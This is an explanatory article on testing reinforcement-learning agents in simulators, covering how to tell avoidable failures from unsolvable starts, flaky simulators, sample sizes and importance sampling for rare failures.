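# Testing reinforcement-learning agents for failures, and telling the agent's errors from situations no agent could survive

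## What it means for a failure to be the agent's fault

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers use the method for robots, drones and self-driving cars. Much of the training happens in simulators, where a crash does no physical damage. Testers use the same simulators to start the trained agent in many different situations and note each time it crashes, falls over or misses its goal.

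A failure shows a defect in the agent only if a better agent could have avoided it. A car that starts a test ten metres from a wall at motorway speed will hit the wall no matter who is driving. Counting that crash against the agent makes it look worse than it is, and an engineer may spend weeks retraining it for a situation that no training can help with. The idea needs more precise terms before a tester can use it, and it is harder to apply when outcomes depend on chance or the agent can't see its whole situation.

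### A driving game

In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues built a small game called Highway for testing agents, and it is simple enough to introduce the terms. The road has a fast left lane and a slow right lane. The other cars keep their lane and speed, but cars may enter or leave the road at random. The agent must drive from one end to the other without hitting another car. At each step it can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. It gets 100 points for reaching the end and loses 100 for a crash.

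Mathematicians describe such a game as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here, the position and speed of every car), a set of actions, a set of possible initial states, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. How the cars reached their current state doesn't affect what happens next. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Following the policy from an initial state produces a run, which is a sequence of states and actions. The failure condition defines which runs count as failures, in this case those that include a crash.

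The tester needs only a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, not a written-out transition function. It also helps to be able to set the state by hand, so that a test can begin anywhere, and to set the random seed, the number that fixes all chance events in a run. With the seed fixed, the same policy from the same starting condition produces exactly the same run every time.

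### Why there is no answer key

In software engineering, a test oracle is a procedure that separates a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys several decades of attempts to automate test oracles. Some errors are easy to detect automatically. For example, a program that crashes has something wrong with it, whatever it was meant to compute. But a car crash in Highway doesn't by itself show that the agent made an error, because a perfect driver might have crashed too.

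To know whether a perfect driver would have crashed, the tester needs to know what a perfect driver would do. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares this problem to checking a program's output without knowing the correct output, because in most environments where people use reinforcement learning, the best possible solution is either unknown or can't be found by analysis. Human experts could judge individual cases, but not thousands of test runs.

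Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues pointed out in *Debugging a Policy* (2022) that deciding whether a policy did as well as possible is at least as hard as finding the best plan, yet people want testing precisely where finding the best plan is infeasible. Anyone who could compute the best policy would use it instead of training another.

Steinmetz and colleagues settle for oracles that confirm some bugs and miss others, but raise no false alarms. Narrowing the question also helps. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, note that an agent learns to reach its goal both quickly and safely, whereas a safety tester asks only whether the agent could have stayed safe. That problem is still hard in general, but it was often quick to solve in their experiments.

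### Two definitions of a policy bug

A policy bug is a state from which the tested policy does worse than the best possible policy. Steinmetz and colleagues formalize this by comparing V(π, s), the score of policy π when it starts from state s, with Vbest(s), the best score any policy can get from s. State s is a bug in π if V(π, s) is lower than Vbest(s), and the size of the difference measures how bad the bug is.

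The score can be anything the tester cares about, such as travel time, energy or arrival at the goal, so a state may be a bug by one measure and not by another. An example from He and colleagues is a robot arm that finishes its task but wastes energy. For failure testing, Steinmetz and colleagues score a run 1 if it avoids the failure condition and 0 otherwise. A bug is then a state where the tested policy scores 0 and some other policy scores 1, which they call an avoidable failure.

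Eniser and colleagues define a bug using probability, which suits games that involve chance, such as Highway. Let P(π, s) be the probability that a run of policy π from state s fails, and let Pmin(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy achieves from s. The state is a bug if P(π, s) is greater than Pmin(s). This is the value definition with failure probability as the score, and when nothing happens by chance, it is equivalent to the avoidable-failure definition.

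Both definitions concern states, so finding the faulty decision is a separate task. A state can be a bug even if the agent's action in it is good. Jain and colleagues observe that if the agent is going to accelerate into a wall, the corner it turned correctly 27 steps earlier is also a bug state.

Steinmetz and colleagues explain that looking for bad actions from the beginning can fail, because a policy can fail even when each of its actions belongs to some ideal policy. Suppose a road connects two junctions, each with its own exit to the destination, and only arrival counts, not travel time. Driving from the western junction to the eastern one is harmless, since the agent can still leave by the eastern exit. Driving from east to west is harmless for the same reason. But a policy that does both goes back and forth forever and never reaches the destination.

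A stricter tradition, from AI planning, considers which outcomes are possible and ignores their probabilities. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) defines a state as unsafe if no policy can guarantee to avoid failure from it, so a state can be unsafe even when failure is unlikely. Suppose that in some state a lorry ahead has a 2% chance of shedding its load in a way that nobody could dodge. A careful policy crashes 2% of the time there, and a reckless one 90%. Under the probability definition, the state is a bug in the reckless policy, which crashes 88 percentage points more often than the careful one. Under the worst-case definition, the state is unsafe whatever the policy, so all policies get the same score and the reckless one has no bug. A tester who uses the worst-case definition therefore has to keep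 freak events out of the model, or hardly any failure will count as the agent's fault.

### Hopeless starts, hard starts and plain errors

An unsolvable start is a starting condition from which every policy fails. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse robot that keeps failing to deliver its packages. The robot's model of the warehouse may leave out slippery tiles, or a pallet may be blocking every route, in which case the fix is to move the pallet. The two cases look alike from the outside, and Mehta and colleagues complain that people reflexively blame the agent.

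Some starts are hard but solvable. In Highway, for example, the agent might have to change lanes very early to reach a gap in traffic before it closes. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, measure a test's difficulty by running a set of trained policies on it and taking the share that fail, provided at least one passes. With five policies, the hardest test confirmed to be solvable is one that four fail. If all five fail, they score the test zero and drop it because nothing shows that it can be solved, though a sixth policy might still solve it.

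An agent that fails a hard start has committed an avoidable failure, just like an agent that runs into the back of a slow car on an empty road. The collision is a plain policy error that most other trained agents would not have made. Difficulty measures how many other agents would also fail, and it does not affect whether the failure was avoidable.

In a realistic simulator, nobody can tell by inspection which starting situations an agent could survive. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the driving simulator CARLA, where 66 numbers describe each test, and judged it impractical to check whether every configuration was feasible. They warn that leaving infeasible tests in the data makes crash rates look too high.

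### Splitting a failure rate in two

How much too high is a matter of arithmetic. At each start, the tested policy's failure probability is the sum of Pmin(s), which no policy can get below, and the excess P(π, s) − Pmin(s). Averaging over all starts gives

average failure rate = average of Pmin(s) + average of [P(π, s) − Pmin(s)].

The first average is the unavoidable part and belongs to the situations. The second belongs to the agent. Take an invented set of 1,000 Highway starts:

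| Starts | Number | Best policy fails | Tested policy fails | Unavoidable part | Excess part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision already certain | 30 | 100% | 100% | 3.0 points | 0 |
| Dense traffic | 70 | 20% | 50% | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Light traffic | 900 | 0% | 2% | 0 | 1.8 points |
| All | 1,000 | 4.4% | 8.3% | 4.4 points | 3.9 points |

The agent fails 8.3% of the time, but 4.4 percentage points of that are failures no agent could have avoided, so only 3.9 points are the agent's fault. Suppose retraining lowers the failure rate to 6.0%. The total rate falls by a little over a quarter. But the unavoidable 4.4 points stay the same, so the avoidable failures fall from 3.9 points to 1.6, a drop of nearly three fifths.

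Pmin(s) is rarely known in real cases, but another agent's failure rate can put an upper bound on it. In CARLA, the agent that Kang and colleagues tested failed 7.2% of the time from random starts, and their best other policy failed 2.5% of the time. If both rates apply to the same distribution of starts, the unavoidable part is at most 2.5 percentage points and the excess is at least 4.7. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground, their agent failed 1.6% of the time and the other policy 0%, so practically all of the agent's failures were excess.

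The share of unavoidable failures can be quite different when the tester seeks out difficult states. Eniser and colleagues gathered test states for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, partly by letting the craft take random actions first. They ran a search from the states where the agent failed and found that at least half of those failures were unavoidable. Random actions easily put the lander in a state where nothing can save it, so a search for failures is likely to find unavoidable ones along with real bugs.

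Much earlier testing work did not separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. It looked for events in the environment that would make a system fail, and counted every failure it found. Steinmetz and colleagues remark that this makes sense only if the designers have made sure that failure is always avoidable. A failure is avoidable if the tested policy fails and another policy would succeed, and they point out that earlier work used only the first half of this definition.

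### The trouble with hindsight

When the environment involves chance, testers can badly misapply the definition by replaying each failed run with the same random seed and calling the failure avoidable if any choice would have won.

Suppose the agent must commit to the left or right lane before an obstacle appears in one of them, with equal probability. Every policy crashes half the time, whether it always goes left, always goes right, or picks at random. Pmin(s) is therefore one half, and because every policy achieves this minimum, none has a bug here.

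Over 1,000 seeds, the left-going policy crashes on about 500. Retraining the agent to go right would clear all of these failures but produce about 500 new ones, so the unavoidable part of the failure rate is 50 points and the excess is zero. A tester who judges seed by seed would record the reverse, an unavoidable part of zero and an excess of 50 points, because on each failed seed the obstacle came up on the left and going right would have been safe.

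The tester's mistake is to let the alternative policy change from seed to seed. Picking the best outcome on each seed assumes knowledge of the future, so the average of those outcomes is always at least as good as the best average outcome of a single policy, and usually better. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022) study this gap in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, using problems such as assigning computing jobs to servers, where the agent's actions don't affect demand. A usable policy has to be non-anticipatory, meaning that it can depend only on what has already happened.

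One of their examples is a sailor who picks a route before knowing the wind. With an east wind (probability 0.49), route 1 takes 100 units of time and route 2 takes 1. With a west wind (0.51), they take 50 and 51. Route 1 averages 74.5 and route 2 averages 26.5, so a sensible sailor always takes route 2. Yet on 51% of trips, route 1 would have been quicker by one unit. A sailor with perfect foresight would average 25.99, only about half a unit better. Counting choices that look wrong in hindsight therefore makes an ideal sailor seem mistaken on most trips, even though the time lost is very small.

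Eniser and colleagues call a failure a seed-bug if some other policy would have avoided it under the same seed. They warn that a seed-bug need not be a real bug, because decisions that fail on one seed may succeed on others. They use seed-bugs anyway because they are much faster to check than failure probabilities. In LunarLander, 98% of the seed-bugs that their basic oracle reported were also bugs when they estimated failure probabilities from 50 runs per state. But chance in that game only varies the thrust of the engines, so a policy chosen with knowledge of the seed has little advantage. The two notions coincide when nothing is random, but when a lot depends on events after the agent commits to a choice, as with the two lanes, it can happen that none of the seed-bugs are real bugs.

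The same caution applies to the difficulty score of Betten and colleagues, whose tests each consist of a state and the key that fixes all randomness. If their set of policies contains an always-left and an always-right policy, every two-lane test counts as solvable, with a difficulty of one half, only because some policy happened to be in the correct lane.

### Avoidable by whom?

Like fixing the seed, letting the alternative policy read state that the agent cannot observe gives it an unfair advantage. In a variant of the two-lane example, the obstacle is there from the start, but behind a bend where the agent cannot see it until too late. Nothing is random once the run begins. The simulator's state includes the obstacle, so a policy that reads the whole state always picks the free lane, and Pmin(s) is zero. The agent sees the same empty road every time and again fails on half the starts.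 Under a literal reading of the definition, these failures are bugs, even though no policy limited to the agent's observations could do better.

Research on training methods faces the same problem when it uses regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best possible result in a given level of a game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits average regret into two parts. The first is the policy's shortfall from the best single policy for the whole mixture of levels. The second, irreducible regret, remains when the agent cannot tell which level it is in and the levels call for different behaviour. A search for high regret can therefore settle on levels where the agent has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that the agent may already be optimal on such levels given what it can observe, while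 training neglects other levels where the agent could still improve.

Calling a failure "avoidable" requires stating which alternatives the agent is compared with. The widest set includes choices made with knowledge of the random seed. A narrower set allows only policies that see the full state but not the future, and a still narrower one allows only policies that receive the same observations as the agent. Each restriction can raise the lowest achievable failure rate but never lower it, so the share of failures attributed to the agent can only shrink or stay the same. Suppose an agent fails 54% of the time at a blind bend, where the best full-state policy never fails and the best policy with the agent's observations fails 50% of the time. The full-state comparison attributes all 54 percentage points to the agent, while the equal-observation comparison attributes 4 to the agent and the other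 50 to its inability to see round the bend.

The right comparison depends on what the tester can change. Mehta and colleagues count features missing from the agent's model of the world as an agent error, like a badly chosen reward. In one of their cases, an agent walks into lava because its model does not include lava. Their classification is reasonable for someone responsible for the whole machine, since a better sensor or a fuller model would prevent the failure. But these failures are as unavoidable as the wall at ten metres if the tester can only retrain the network on the inputs it already has.

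Testers can also limit the alternatives by how far they depart from the tested policy. Jain and colleagues ask whether some safe policy differs from the tested one in at most r decisions along any run. If r = 1 is enough, changing a single decision along each run avoids the failure from that state. If no small r works, the failure may still be avoidable, but only by an agent that behaves quite differently.

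## Choosing the starting conditions, the failure condition and the number of runs

Before running a test, the tester has to decide which features of the situation to vary and how far, which outcomes count as failures, and how many runs to do. These decisions determine what a failure rate means, and careless ones also create starting conditions that no agent could survive.

Kang and colleagues tested agents on three common benchmarks that differ greatly in size. One is MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine starts in a valley and has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb out. The other two are BipedalWalker, the two-legged robot on rough ground, and the driving simulator CARLA.

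| Benchmark | Numbers that describe a start | Numbers varied | A run fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 (position and velocity) | 1 (position) | the car does not reach the hilltop within 200 steps |
| BipedalWalker | 15 (terrain) | 15 | the robot falls within 300 steps |
| CARLA | 66 (route, weather, the agent's car, other vehicles) | 63 | the car collides or does not arrive within 200 steps |

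### Step limits and ranges

Even in a simple benchmark, testers must judge which starts are fair, and excluding a start because it looks hopeless can hide real failures. Kang and colleagues fixed the velocity in MountainCar to avoid starts they considered invalid, such as a car at rest at the bottom of the valley. That example is doubtful, because the standard version of the game starts the car at rest near the bottom, and trained agents routinely climb out.

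A step limit can make a start unsolvable without any change to the physical situation. Let T(s) be the fewest steps in which any policy can reach the goal from start s. Under a limit of L steps, the start is unsolvable if T(s) > L. For example, if the fastest possible climb from a start takes 120 steps, every agent fails under a limit of 100, but an agent that runs out of time under a limit of 200 could have avoided the failure.

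When the agent only has to survive, a longer step limit can only add failures. A walking robot that falls at step 400 passes a 300-step test but fails a 600-step one. A robot that stands still for 300 steps also passes the shorter test, so a tester who cares about walking also needs to require a minimum distance.

The CARLA condition mixes the two kinds, since a longer limit gives the car more time both to arrive and to crash. A limit that suits a short route may also be too short for a longer one. At 20 steps per second, a common setting in CARLA, 200 steps last ten seconds. Covering 150 metres in that time requires an average speed of 54 km/h, so one red light could make the start unsolvable for a driver who obeys the law.

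The range of starting conditions can also make some runs unsolvable. Suppose no policy can land a spacecraft against a sideways force of more than 800 units. If the tester draws the force uniformly between −1,000 and 1,000, a fifth of the starts are unsolvable. Narrowing the range to −800 to 800 removes them. In BipedalWalker, too wide a range might include a step too high for the robot to climb. In a driving test, the range of positions might let another vehicle start on top of the agent's car, so that they have already collided when the run begins.

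### Constraints hidden among many variables

A tester can plot every start and look for impossible regions when there are only two variables, but with 66, values that are reasonable separately may be impossible together. For example, a lorry and the agent's car may each have a reasonable position, yet overlap. Sixty-six variables form 2,145 pairs, compared with 105 for the 15 variables of BipedalWalker. If each pair clashed in one random draw in 10,000, independently of the others, about 19% of starts would contain a clash. Some constraints involve more than two variables, for example when a parked lorry and a broken-down car together block the only route.

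Many of these constraints are implicit, so the tester has no list to check a starting condition against. Kang and colleagues instead used a second agent to confirm that success was possible.

The actual starting conditions may also differ from those the tester requested. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA does not record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it placed. A test meant for heavy traffic may therefore run on a nearly empty road, in which case a pass is not evidence that the agent can handle heavy traffic.

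Explicit rules can remove some bad configurations in advance. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) applied such rules to six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as passing a block from one arm to the other or opening a microwave. They set a separate step limit for each task, from 400 steps for hammering a block to 1,500 for opening the microwave. Each test introduces a fault, such as hiding an object from the camera, moving an object, delaying an arm or making a gripper let go too early. The policies learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the same testing method applies to both.

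Without the rules, 416 of 600 attempts to generate a test (69%) produced a valid one. With the rules, random drawing produced 539 valid tests in 600 attempts (90%). The full EAST generator, which also spreads its tests over many combinations of task, policy and fault, produced 515 in 600 (86%). In a separate comparison on 480 candidate tests, switching off the check on simulator and physical limits cut the valid share from 81% to 61%.

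A run is "valid" here if the simulator made the requested change and recorded enough to judge the run, even if no policy could have passed.

### Separating the outcomes of a run

EAST assigns each run one of six outcomes:

- The software or hardware breaks down, so the run is no evidence about the policy.
- The test is invalid, because the records do not confirm the requested change or are too incomplete to judge the run.
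- The change takes place, but the policy never meets the intended hazard.
- The policy fails at the task without breaking a safety requirement.
- The policy meets the hazard and handles it safely, for example by stopping or recovering.
- The policy meets the hazard and breaks a safety requirement.

In 1,600 runs with injected faults, Tian and colleagues counted 699 that violated a safety requirement, 531 that encountered the intended hazard without a violation, and 370 ordinary task failures. None of the 370 encountered the hazard, so we can't tell from them how the policy would have handled it. The violation rate is 44% of all runs, or 57% of the runs that encountered the hazard. Counting the ordinary failures as violations would raise the overall rate to 67%, making the safety problem look about one and a half times as large as it was.

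Under the CARLA condition in the table above, a car that waits behind a broken-down lorry until time runs out counts as a failure, just like a car that hits a pedestrian, even if waiting was the best any driver could have done.

An agent can also break a safety requirement on the way to completing its task. In another experiment, this happened in 281 of 1,661 valid runs with injected faults. In one of them, the robot released a container in the wrong place before eventually releasing it in the right one.

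These categories don't show whether a violation was avoidable. One type of fault changed the timing of the handover, so that one arm could release the block before the other was ready. All 200 runs with this fault broke a safety requirement. Perhaps no policy can save the block after a forced release. If so, the test caused these 200 violations, rather than errors by the policies. Excluding these runs leaves 499 violations in 1,400 runs, or 36%.

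### How many random starts to run

The simplest baseline is to draw starting conditions at random and count the failures. If n independent runs produce k failures, the estimated failure rate is k/n, but another n starting conditions would give a somewhat different count.

An agent with a true failure rate of p passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this probability is 5% when p is about 0.3%. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3%. The bound is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs. The random CARLA tests that Kang and colleagues ran took about 18 seconds each. At that speed, 30,000 runs would take more than six days.

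Kang and colleagues estimated each agent's failure rate from 1,000 random starts. The rate was 1.6% in BipedalWalker (95% confidence interval roughly 1.0% to 2.6%), 7.2% in CARLA (5.8% to 9.0%) and 1.1% in MountainCar (0.6% to 2.0%). These intervals come from the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions. The 16 failures in BipedalWalker are therefore compatible with true rates that differ by a factor of more than two.

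Comparing two agents takes even more runs. Suppose retraining cuts an agent's failure rate from 1.6% to 0.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 2,900 separate starts for each agent. Running both agents on the same starts can reduce this number, because both then face the same difficulty.

Confidence intervals account only for random sampling error. If a fifth of the starting conditions are unsolvable, more runs will give a more precise estimate of a failure rate that still includes failures no agent could avoid.

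When chance events occur within a run, the tester must also choose between running new starts and repeating old ones. Suppose there are m starts with r runs each. The variance of the estimated average failure rate is V/m + W/(mr), where V is the variance of the failure probability between starts and W is the average variance within a start. For a fixed total of N = mr runs, this equals (rV + W)/N, which is smallest when r = 1, so new starts are better than repeats for estimating the average.

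Repeated runs from one starting condition estimate only how often the agent fails from that condition. If the agent passes ten in a row, its failure probability there could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Simulators that give different results on identical tests

In many large simulators, a fixed random seed does not always reproduce a run exactly, so testers may need to repeat a test with the same seed. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although neither the test nor the program has changed.

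Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran random driving tests ten times each in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used five combinations of simulator and driving system, with 1,000 tests in four of them and 100 in the slowest. The share of tests whose verdict changed between runs ranged from zero to 74%, depending on the combination and the requirement being tested. For the requirement to keep a distance from other cars, it was 6% in the CARLA simulator with the Pylot driving system and 74% in the BeamNG simulator. On a one-lane road with no other traffic, it was 1%.

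In one CARLA test, the car missed a cyclist on one run and hit the cyclist on another. Both runs looked realistic. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one with a physically impossible event, in which the street vanished beneath the car. Discarding physically impossible runs would therefore leave most of the flakiness.

Running each test only once can miss many failures. With Pylot, Amini and colleagues found 19 tests that broke the distance requirement when each ran once, and 66 when each ran ten times and counted as a failure if any run failed. They report a much larger increase for CARLA's built-in driver, from 0 to 645. This is hard to accept because reruns can add failures only among tests whose verdict varies between runs, and they had earlier counted only 66 such tests in 1,000.

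Newer driving systems have the same problem. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and in 96 of them (43.6%) the number of violations differed between runs. They counted runs as different even when the verdict was the same, such as when one run had one collision and another had two.

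Only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied in tests of a reinforcement-learning agent in MetaDrive, a lighter driving simulator. The agents and scenarios were different, so the two figures can't be used to rank the simulators. But the MetaDrive figure shows that results can be highly repeatable. In EAST, all 1,600 exact replays also reproduced the original safety-relevant behaviour.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several parts of a simulator that can cause the variation: the physics engine, rounding in arithmetic, the scheduling of events, image processing and communication delays. A computer rounds after every operation, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that tiny differences of this kind in the positions of surrounding cars grow during a run. In one of their scenarios,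 another car cut in ahead of the agent on one run and caused a severe crash, but on another run it stayed behind and the agent recovered from a milder collision.

In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs differed within the first three observations, which suggests most of the variation arises while the simulator sets up the scene. Kang and colleagues used the same release of CARLA, so some of the crashes they counted may not happen again on a rerun.

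Rerunning the tested agent from the same start can show that the start is solvable. If the agent passes even once, its failure probability from that start is below one, so Pmin(s) is too. The agent may still have no bug there, because it may have failed through bad luck that no policy could make less likely, as in the two-lane example.

Testers often discard flaky tests. The dataset behind *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) leaves them out, and they made up 1% to 5% of the tests. But discarding them can bias the measured failure rate. Suppose an agent always fails on 2% of starts and fails half the time on another 4%. Its true failure rate is 4%, but excluding the flaky starts gives 2.1%.

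*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and searching for failures that occur in both. The agent must then work in both simulators, and Osikowicz and colleagues note that driving systems built for CARLA need substantial changes to run in MetaDrive.

They advise measuring flakiness before the main experiment, with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each. At five minutes per run, this minimum takes 25 hours. It is enough to reveal a badly flaky simulator, but not to rule out flakiness in individual scenarios. If an agent fails from a given starting condition one time in ten, ten runs have only a 65% chance of including a failure.

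### Automating the setup with Gimitest

Most simulators offer no ready way to choose the initial state, so testers have to write extra code for it. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that handles this for simulators with the interface of Gymnasium, a widely used collection of reinforcement-learning tasks. The tool wraps the tester's own code around the interface's reset function, which begins a run, and its step function, which carries out one action.

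After a reset, this code can overwrite the state to start the run from the chosen conditions. Before or after each step, it can change the state or the agent's observation and check the failure condition. A logger stores the states, actions and rewards. Gymnasium also reports whether a run ended by itself or was cut short, for example by a step limit, so the tester can count timeouts separately from crashes.

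Gross and colleagues demonstrated the tool on LunarLander, keeping the landscape fixed and varying only the initial force on the spacecraft, from −1,000 to 1,000 units in each of two directions. A run failed if the lander crashed or left the screen. They used the same setup for random testing and two guided searches. The guided searches found particular clusters of failures, while random testing showed that the agent was especially unsafe when the force pushed it down and to the right. The experiment does not show whether another policy could have landed from those starts, so part of the range may be too harsh for any policy.

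The tool can also pass a simulator's source code to a language model. In a trial with CartPole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart, GPT-4 picked out parameters such as gravity, cart mass and pole length, and wrote tests that changed them. A person still has to check that the pole can be balanced at the chosen values.

Gimitest cannot yet run tests in parallel. Gross and colleagues have not studied it with external simulators such as CARLA, where runs are slow and invalid starts are hardest to recognize.

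## Estimating rare failures and searching over random events

Random testing is practical for an agent that fails in one run out of fifty, but not for one that fails in one out of 100,000. An agent with failure rate p fails once in 1/p runs on average, but measuring p takes far more runs. After n random runs, the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100/p runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule in powers of ten, with an error of 10% requiring 10ʳ⁺² samples if the failure probability is about 10⁻ʳ.

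Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested simulated humanoid robots that had learned to stand without falling. Their median agent fell once in about 110,000 runs, and random testing took 77 hours on average to find one fall. At that speed, random testing takes:

| Aim | Runs | For this agent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| See one failure, on average | 1/p | 110,000 | 3 days |
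| Have a 95% chance of seeing a failure | 3/p | 330,000 | 10 days |
| Measure the failure rate to within about 10% | 100/p | 11 million | 320 days |

Training the agent took fewer than 300,000 runs. Random testing for 300,000 runs would still have about a 7% chance of finding no falls.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a failure rate by drawing dangerous starts more often than they really occur, then correcting the estimate for this. Suppose 1% of a car's starts are on icy roads, where it crashes in 1% of runs, and the rest are on dry roads, where it crashes once in a million runs. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 1 in 10,000. In 10,000 random runs, the tester can expect about one crash and has a 36% chance of seeing none.

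Suppose the tester instead takes half of the 10,000 starts from icy roads. Each start gets a weight equal to its true probability divided by the tester's probability of drawing it. The weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for an icy start and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for a dry one. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of runs. About 50 of the 5,000 icy runs end in a crash, and probably none of the dry ones, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02/10,000 = 0.0001, which is almost exactly right. Measuring the rate to within 10% now takes about 39,000 runs instead of 990,000.

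The estimate is correct on average for any sampling distribution that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, but with a poorly chosen distribution it can vary widely from one set of samples to the next. Uesato and colleagues show that the error is smallest when the tester draws each start x in proportion to p(x)√f(x), where p(x) is the true probability of x and f(x) is the probability that the agent fails from x. In the example, √f is 0.1 on ice and 0.001 on dry roads, so the best split is almost exactly half icy starts and half dry ones.

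The method goes wrong when the tester overlooks a kind of failure. Suppose another 1% of starts are in fog, where the car also crashes in 1% of runs, but the tester draws fog only once in 10,000 runs. The true failure rate is now about 2 in 10,000. In 99% of experiments with 10,000 runs, no fog run crashes, so the estimate is about half the true rate and nothing in the results reveals the error. In the other 1%, a single crash with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about fifty times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

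Importance sampling estimates the total failure rate, including failures no agent could avoid. If nothing random happens during a run and the tester can tell which failures were avoidable, the tester can use the same weights to estimate the rate of avoidable failures. Counting failures without weights can badly misstate the avoidable share. Suppose 10,000 runs produce 40 unavoidable failures, each with a weight of 0.02, and two avoidable ones, each with a weight of 1.98. The unavoidable failures are 95% of the count, but their weights add up to only 0.8, compared with 3.96 for the avoidable ones, so avoidable failures make up 83% of the estimated failure rate.

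### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

To choose a good sampling distribution, the tester needs a rough idea of where the agent fails, but an agent that almost never fails provides few examples. Uesato and colleagues took their examples from the agent's training, when earlier versions failed much more often. Training had already produced this data, so they needed no extra runs to collect it.

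They trained a neural network, the failure predictor, to estimate the probability that the agent would fail from a given start. Its inputs also include how far training had progressed and how much random exploration the agent was doing. To find a failure, they drew 10,000 random starts for the humanoid (1,000 for driving), ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew random starts, kept each with a probability that rose with its predicted risk, and weighted the results as above.

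The experiments used the humanoid and a car in the racing simulator TORCS, with five trained agents for each. Each search figure is the median over five agents.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| What varies between starts | shape of the track | initial standing pose |
| A run fails if | the car hits a wall | the head drops below 0.7 m |
| Runs to find a failure: random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
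| Runs to find a failure: with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate: random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate: with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor cut the runs needed to find a failure by a median factor of 198 in driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was still 27 and 61 times faster than random testing. The gains were smaller, about 14-fold and 34-fold, for estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability. An estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes much to the rate, whereas a search can stop at the first failure.

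A simpler method is to rerun the agent from the starting conditions that led to failures in training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure. It found none for one agent, because that agent had learned to handle all of those conditions but still failed in others.

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, even after 500,000 runs, so it could not rank those 36. Their method picked a version at least three times as reliable as the one random testing picked. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the most reliable.

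The method assumes that earlier versions of the agent fail from similar starts to the final one, though not necessarily equally often. If training makes every start a hundred times safer, the predictor still works, because only the relative chances of failure matter. But training might remove the old failures and introduce a new one. For example, a robot might learn a stiffer stance and topple from poses that earlier versions could handle. The predictor would then direct testing to the wrong starts. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against millions of random runs, 20 million for the humanoid, but a tester who needs the method can't run that many. They suggest running random tests alongside it, which at worst doubles the amount of testing but won't reveal a new failure that is very rare.

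Unsolvable starts cause a different problem, because a tester who knew the failure probability of every start would choose them first. The fastest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the start where failure is most likely, and an unsolvable start has a failure probability of 100%. Earlier versions of the agent all fail there too, so a predictor can easily learn that probability.

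Uesato and colleagues guarded against this by taking the humanoid's initial poses from runs in which another trained agent stayed upright. This is good evidence that the poses are solvable, though a pose from the last moments of a run shows only that the other agent survived for those moments. For the tracks, their only similar precaution was to reject those that crossed themselves. Since the only failure is hitting a wall, a slow enough driver could presumably get round every track.

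### Mazes that should be easy

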